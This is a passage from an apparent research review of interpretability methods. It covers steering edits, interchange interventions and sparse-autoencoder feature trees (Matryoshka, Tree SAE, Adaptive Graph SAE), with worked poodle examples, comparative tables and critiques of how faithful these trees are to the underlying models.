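Successful edits can also be interpreted in more than one way. An edit at every layer can push the model into a state that no ordinary sentence produces, and its response to that state may be poor evidence of how it normally answers. Adding a direction tests whether it can change the answer, while removing it tests whether the model needs it. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found the relation "more general than" easier to add to Llama 3.1 8B than to remove, but they measured the effect on a probe, not on the model's answers. Sakata and colleagues subtract the old parent and add the new one in a single edit, so their results can't separate the two effects.

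They did test which layers matter in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Layers edited | Steering success |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

Editing in the middle range has almost no effect, even though it includes layer 12, from which LHE takes its representation of "Tokyo". By that stage the model has probably copied the information it uses from "Tokyo" to later positions in the text, so what remains at "Tokyo" is easy to read but no longer affects the output much. The early edits may work by making Tokyo resemble a French city before the model has retrieved its country, in which case they change the child's identity rather than a stored link to its parent.

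Vision models show a similar mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but replacing those parts didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though a probe could read little about the count, so a poor probe result doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information.

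### Swapping and removing instead of adding

Researchers can avoid unnatural states by copying part of a representation from another input, because the model itself produced the copied values. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used this approach to test whether four models rely on category membership. They invented a property, "daxable", and asked questions such as whether robins are daxable if birds are. They then trained a method to find the part of the representation that carries the answer to "is a robin a kind of bird?". Copying that part from a related pair into an unrelated one should change the model's answer from no to yes.

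At the best location in each model, the answers followed the swap in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. The method did worse when Rodriguez and colleagues trained it to produce two arbitrary words instead of yes and no, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the high scores. This supports the view that models use parent categories, but success fell to between 63 and 67 per cent on a harder test, which used only members with low similarity to the category and non-members with high similarity. By the test's measure, which is based on human judgements, a bee is more similar to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). The part of the representation that carries category membership evidently also carries similarity. A viewer who saw penguins and robins on the same branch of a tree might wrongly expect the model to treat them alike.

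In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. They invented eight things with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree, and gave those on the same branch shared properties. After further training on sentences about these properties, language models were more likely to extend a new property to a close relative than to a distant one. Clustering one model's representations recovered the whole tree after this training but not before. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the models no longer preferred close relatives. The shared properties in the text therefore caused the preference, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs its internal tree to express it, because the same sentences could have produced the tree and the preference separately.

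Removing a structure from a model directly tests whether the model needs it, and experiments on trees within a task have given conflicting results. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the shortest path between two points in a small tree described in the prompt. They found directions that encode the depth of each point and the distance between points, then removed them from a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the same number of its most prominent directions. On written maths problems, removing the distance directions lowered a chat model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, compared with 6 for random directions. It lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 2.75 for random directions.

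Three of the same researchers reached the opposite result with much smaller models. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the network uses depth and distance to form this link, so the removal test may have missed their role. A tree drawn from these representations would show the nesting accurately but omit the link that the answer depends on.

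## Feature trees from sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to look for, such as a city's country or the depth of a bracket. Without such a list, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it. Even an SAE for a small language model can have tens of thousands of features, so a tree is an attractive way to organise them. But the tree depends on the dictionary as well as on the model, and the dictionary can lose some of the model's structure or add structure that the model doesn't have.

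### Rewriting a representation as a few features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a representation x into a list of activations h with one number per feature, and a decoder, which turns h back into an approximation of x. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the activations)

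Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W_D is a unit vector giving one feature's direction. The first part of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps the activations few and small. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Suppose a model represents dogs in general by (4, 0) and poodles by (4, 3). An SAE could have a "dog" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "poodle detail" feature with direction (0, 1). For a poodle, activations of 4 and 3 give an exact reconstruction, 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7.

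### Splitting and absorption

The penalty falls to 0.5 if the second feature instead points in the direction of poodles, (0.8, 0.6), because a single activation of 5 then reconstructs (4, 3) exactly. The encoder only has to switch "dog" off for poodles, which it can do with the weights (1, −4/3). These give 4 for a dog in general and 4 − 4 = 0 for a poodle. The "dog" feature now responds to every dog except poodles, which is an example of feature absorption. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature responds specifically to that name.

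Absorption can mislead the viewer of a tree in two ways. If the tree links features that are active together, "poodle" will be missing from the "dog" branch, because the two features are never active together. The viewer may conclude that the model doesn't treat poodles as dogs, although the first number in its representation is 4 for both. The viewer may also expect switching off "dog" to affect what the model writes about poodles, but it would not.

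Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose the model represents greyhounds by (4, −3). A dictionary with the directions (0.8, 0.6) for poodles and (0.8, −0.6) for greyhounds doesn't need a "dog" feature, since even (4, 0) is the sum of 2.5 times each direction. A tree of these features has no "dog" node unless the drawing method adds one. Clustering might not group the two breeds either, because the cosine between their directions is only 0.28. The size of the dictionary therefore determines whether the viewer sees one general concept or several unrelated ones, even though the model is the same.

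### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduces both problems. It puts its features in order and requires the first few to reconstruct x without the rest, then a larger group that includes them, and finally the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these groups:

loss = sum over groups of |x − x̂ from that group|²

In the poodle example, let the first group contain only "dog". If "dog" is active at 4, the first group's error is 3² = 9. If "poodle" has absorbed "dog", so that "dog" is inactive, the error is 4² + 3² = 25. Both full dictionaries reconstruct x exactly, so keeping "dog" active lowers the nested loss by 16, far more than the 0.2 by which absorption lowers the penalty.

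The benefit also appears in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. A standard benchmark measures absorption with first-letter features, where a single feature should be enough to detect, say, words that begin with S. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an absorption score of 51.4 for an ordinary SAE and 12.7 for a Matryoshka SAE.

A Matryoshka SAE puts broad features before narrow ones but doesn't specify which narrow feature belongs to which broad one, so researchers have to add those links afterwards to draw a tree. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) links a child feature in an image model to a parent if the parent is active nearly everywhere the child is, giving more weight to strong activations. It compares small patches instead of whole images, because "cow" and "field" often appear in the same photograph without one being the parent of the other.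 The unlabelled links still don't distinguish kinds from parts. "Leatherback turtle", a kind of turtle, and "turtle shell", a part of one, can both be children of "turtle".

Some displays at least show how strong each link is. The web application in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) draws "feature families", with arrows from general parent features to specific child features, and lists how often each child occurs with its parent.

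Researchers can also learn the links between features instead of counting how often features occur together. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train one SAE on image patches and another on whole images, then predict each whole-image feature from a small set of patch features. They tested the links on photographs whose parts people had labelled, such as a bird's wing and tail. In the better of two versions, the learned links found 89 per cent of the correct object–part pairs, against 63 per cent for links based on co-occurrence, and were slightly more precise. This is good evidence that the links match human categories, but it doesn't show that the vision model builds its whole-image representation from those parts, because the prediction runs through the SAEs and not through the model.

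### Building in parents and children

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the tree into the SAE. They start from the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their SAE has a top level of broad features, each with its own small SAE of 16 or 64 child features. The small SAE runs only when its parent feature is active, so a child can't completely absorb its own parent. At most one of a parent's children can be active at a time.

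They trained this design on a billion representations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the representations better than ordinary SAEs and showed less absorption. Some of the learned families look sensible, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

In another test, they translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. With the new design, the English and French sets differed by 8.4 features on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE, so the two languages shared about 3.8 of their eight features with the new design and 3.1 with the ordinary one. The improvement is modest, but the test is useful because features do better on it when they follow meaning rather than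 spelling.

### Checking the links in image models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of SAE on representations from three vision models. For five of them, they linked a child feature to a parent if the parent was active in at least 90 per cent of the child's activations, weighted by strength. The sixth, Muchane's design, already had links. They then checked, among other things, whether children were more specific than their parents, counting a feature as specific if the images that activate it resemble one another. To test this measure, they applied it to ImageNet's official hierarchy, where the child was more specific in 94 per cent of links.

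Muchane's design scored close to zero on this test, although random links would score 50 per cent. Its parents were fairly coherent, but the images that activated its children often had nothing recognisable in common. In one family, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. The architecture guaranteed that parents and children were active together but did not ensure that the children meant anything. The result may not carry over to text, because Grandien and colleagues used only 361 parents and trained on images, whereas Muchane and colleagues used thousands of parents and trained on a language model.

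The other SAEs produced more sensible trees, with some exceptions. One parent responded to birds against an open sky, and its children included pictures of the moon and plants. Grandien and colleagues attribute this group to spurious co-occurrence. Another branch put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". This grouping is probably faithful to the underlying model, CLIP, even though it looks like a mistake, because CLIP learned from images paired with text and places things with the same name close together.

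They also found a milder form of absorption, in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. Ordinary tests miss it because the parent stays active. Every kind of SAE they measured had many families with this pattern. A tree that shows only which features are active would not show it, and a viewer who read the parent's activation as the strength of evidence for "bird" would underrate the clearest examples of particular birds.

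Some branches were nearly duplicates. In the SAE with the deepest tree, about 1,700 features, or about half of the tree, had a sibling that was active on more than half of the images that activated either feature. Many of the tree's apparent distinctions may therefore be slight.

### Tree SAE's test for a parent

Cao and colleagues define activation coverage as the share of a child feature's activations during which the parent is also active. They argue that high coverage is necessary for a parent-child relationship but not sufficient. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" covered a feature for weekdays, as it should. But it also fully covered a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active whenever they appeared. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it qualified as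 a parent of almost any other feature.

They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, take the probe's direction d* as the child's true concept, and compute

score = min(d* · child's direction, d* · parent's direction)

The score is high only if both features point towards the concept. In the poodle example, d* is (0.8, 0.6). Its dot product is 0.6 with the "poodle detail" feature and 0.8 with the "dog" feature, so the score is 0.6. A parent perpendicular to d* would score 0, however often it was active.

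Direction isn't enough to identify a feature's parent either. The second-closest feature to the probe for "Monday" responded to number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and the time feature was third. Only activation coverage shows that the prefix feature is the wrong parent.

Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. A child can be active only if its assigned parent is, and the features from the top of the tree down to any given level must reconstruct x without the levels below. During training, the program reassigns children that are never active to parents with large remaining errors. Cao and colleagues trained it on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with about 24,000 features.

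Cao and colleagues compared SAEs by sampling 100 parents from each and checking whether parent and child were both among the five features closest to the child's probe. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAE than in Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. Tree SAE roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and its siblings were active together less than 3 per cent of the time. But they also prove that Tree SAE's training loss pushes features towards meeting the second condition, so the comparison shows that training achieved its aim without showing that the condition identifies the hierarchy the model has. They acknowledge that some pairs in the tree still fail the condition and that the rigid structure leaves many features unused.

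### Features with more than one parent

Shen and colleagues object that a tree allows each feature only one parent. One feature in their SAE for Gemma-2-2B responds to mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appeals in court, to words such as "appeal" in any context, and to parties in a lawsuit. All three were active in 442 of the child's 484 activations, and when all three were active, the child almost always was too. A tree could keep only one of them, and the best single parent accounts for less than half as much of the child's contribution as all three together.

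Allowing several parents creates more opportunities for false links. Two features may often be active together by coincidence, point in similar directions, or be near copies of each other, and a grandparent can look like a parent. Shen and colleagues cite Grandien and colleagues on this problem. Their method, the Adaptive Graph SAE, therefore accepts or rejects a whole set of parents at once. Its main score is

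fit = 1 − (squared distance between the child's contribution and the parents' total) / (squared length of the child's contribution)

A feature's contribution is its activation times its direction. Suppose the child contributes (4, 3), one parent contributes (4, 0) and another (0, 2). The first parent's fit is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64, and the second's is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32. Together they score 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The method accepts the pair only if

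- all the parents are active in most of the child's activations
- the fit beats that of every smaller subset, and of every other candidate set of the same size, by a margin
- adding the child to its parents makes the reconstruction of x noticeably better, so that the child isn't just a copy.

The graph then guides further training. One step returns absorbed material to the parent features. In the poodle example, activations of 0 for "dog" and 5 for "poodle" would become 4 for "dog" and 3 for the poodle detail, without changing the reconstruction. The method then rebuilds the graph from the revised features and repeats the process until the features and graph stabilize.

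Shen and colleagues first used artificial data in which each feature's true parents were known. Of the 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. They also prepared 32 plausible but false sets of parents.

| SAE | Features recovered | Correct: no parent | Correct: one parent | Correct: two parents | False sets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | 10 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 28 of 32 |
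| HSAE | 23 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 25 of 32 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 32 of 32 |

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents HSAE, which learns several SAEs of different sizes and the links between them at the same time. HSAE and Tree SAE allow each feature only one parent, so neither could have found a pair of parents. Their poor results on features with a single parent are therefore more informative. An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features with perfect reconstruction, so finding the right features isn't enough to show how they are related. However, the artificial data suit the new method because a child feature can be active only when all its parents are, and we don't know whether language models follow this rule.

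### Two papers with opposite rankings

On Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues tested the learned links on text not used in training, checking whether each link still predicted the child's behaviour and whether the child added information beyond its parents. They also asked a language model whether each link made sense, without telling it where the link came from. The first three columns cover children with one parent. The last also includes children with several parents, where the method allows them.

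| SAE | Link holds on new text | Child adds information | Link makes sense | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added later | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, links added later as a tree | 48.3% | 54.5% | 24.3% | 22.4% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

Tree SAE comes last here, although it came first in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. The two studies used different language models and different tests, and each new method won on criteria close to those used in its own training. The first two columns resemble the Adaptive Graph SAE's rules for accepting parents, so its near-perfect scores there are unsurprising. The judgement of meaning is more independent of those rules, and on it the Adaptive Graph SAE leads an ordinary SAE with added links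 by only eight points. The judge still found that almost a quarter of the Adaptive Graph SAE's links made no sense.

Tree SAE also had the lowest absorption score, 5.1, partly because it uses fewer active features. A good absorption score therefore does not guarantee a good tree.

In the Adaptive Graph SAE, 64.8 per cent of features had neither parents nor children, 12.1 per cent were roots, 17.7 per cent had one parent and 5.4 per cent had several. If these proportions are right, most of what the SAE found in this layer isn't hierarchical. A display of only the connected features would make the model look much more orderly.

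Shen and colleagues also changed the features that best identified each of the 26 first letters and observed the model's output on 416 new prompts.

| Average change in the target logit | Ordinary SAE | Adaptive Graph SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the leading feature | 4.22 | 4.79 |
| Removing the leading feature | 3.23 | 3.91 |

Random directions of the same size and unrelated features changed the logit by at most 0.14, so the effects are specific to the chosen features. The new SAE's advantage in effect per feature was 21 per cent for the leading feature but 5 per cent for the best two together. The new SAE seems to gather into one feature what an ordinary SAE spreads over two, as we would expect if it reduces splitting. These edits show that the model's output depends on the features, but they don't test the links between parents and children, since nobody changed a parent and checked whether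 the output changed as we would expect from its children. Sakata and colleagues came closer to this test, without an SAE, when they moved Tokyo to France and asked the model which continent Tokyo was in.

### Features from random networks

Researchers often judge features with an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it, then predicts from that description which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on randomly initialised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. These versions had learned nothing, yet in many settings the SAEs' interpretability scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for the trained models.

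A random network still receives real text, which probably explains the result. Its representations differ from word to word, so an SAE can find an easily described feature for "Monday" even though the network has learned nothing about weeks. A plausible picture isn't evidence that the model has learned anything, as was also true of the polytopes that appeared in random token vectors.

Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is. They don't conclude that SAEs are useless. Muchane and colleagues accept the criticism and rely on absorption and the comparison between languages instead. The comparison is a reasonable response, because there is no reason to expect a random network to represent "dog" and its French translation alike, but they didn't test this by running the comparison on a random network.

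*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment by using a partly untrained SAE. Freezing either the encoder or the decoder made reconstruction modestly worse than full training. When the decoder's directions could move slightly, the SAE closely matched fully trained ones and sometimes beat them. When texts were classified from five features at a time, the frozen versions were 3 to 8 per cent behind. The rest of the SAE still learned from the data, and full training usually did better. But the gap is small enough that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions belong to the model, and trees such as Tree SAE's depend on those directions.

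Cao et al. and Shen et al. compare their trees mainly with those of other SAEs. Building trees the same way from a randomly initialised transformer would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the text and the method alone.

### A second dictionary

Both dictionaries in the poodle example reconstructed the data perfectly, so reconstruction can't determine which one is right. Training a new SAE on the same model may therefore produce different features. Shen and colleagues cite two studies of this problem whose titles give their conclusions: *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026).

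The choice of SAE also affects which concepts appear. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) asks whether SAEs are biased towards certain kinds of concept. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each design works best for concepts with a particular geometry, so switching designs may reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones.

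Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs of almost the same size on the same CLIP representations and applied the same rule for adding links. The SAEs had about 6,140 features each, averaged over three training runs.

| Kind of SAE | Features in the tree | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the 64 largest activations | 2,120 | 80 |
| Separate groups of features | 974 | 3 |
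| Matryoshka, nested by dictionary size | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by number of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit, which explains what is left over at each step | 0 | 0 |

The same model can produce a deep tree, a shallow one or none, depending on the SAE. For each kind of SAE, the totals changed little from run to run, and Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. But two runs could each have about 2,120 connected features and still differ in which features are connected. To test whether the trees are similar, researchers would have to match the features from one run to those from another and count the links that appear in both.

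The Adaptive Graph SAE's graph changed by only 3 per cent in its last round of training, which shows that this single run had settled. A second run from a different starting point could still settle on another graph.

### User studies of feature displays

Several studies have shown people features or the links between them, but did not measure how well people could predict the model's behaviour. In *CFM*, crowd workers rated most pairs of parent and child features as mostly or fully related. A language model also judged which feature in a pair was more general. On the pairs that people had found consistent and related, it agreed with *CFM* about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results support the links as descriptions of the images, but *CFM* did not ask the workers what the model would do. Benou and Riklin Raviv's user study tested whether people could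 interpret their explanations and whether the features had suitable names.

*ConceptViz* (2025) tested a program for exploring a language model's features with 12 computer science students, most of whom already understood sparse autoencoders well. The study evaluated whether the program was easy to use and helped the students understand and explore features. One example from the paper shows why users need to check what they find by exploring. A user interested in superheroes noticed a promising feature close to the one they had selected, but testing showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

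Nobody seems to have tested whether a feature tree helps people predict a language model's behaviour. Researchers could show participants several of the model's answers and ask which would change if a parent feature were switched off. Some participants would see the real tree, some a plain list of the same features, and some a tree built from a randomly initialised copy of the model.
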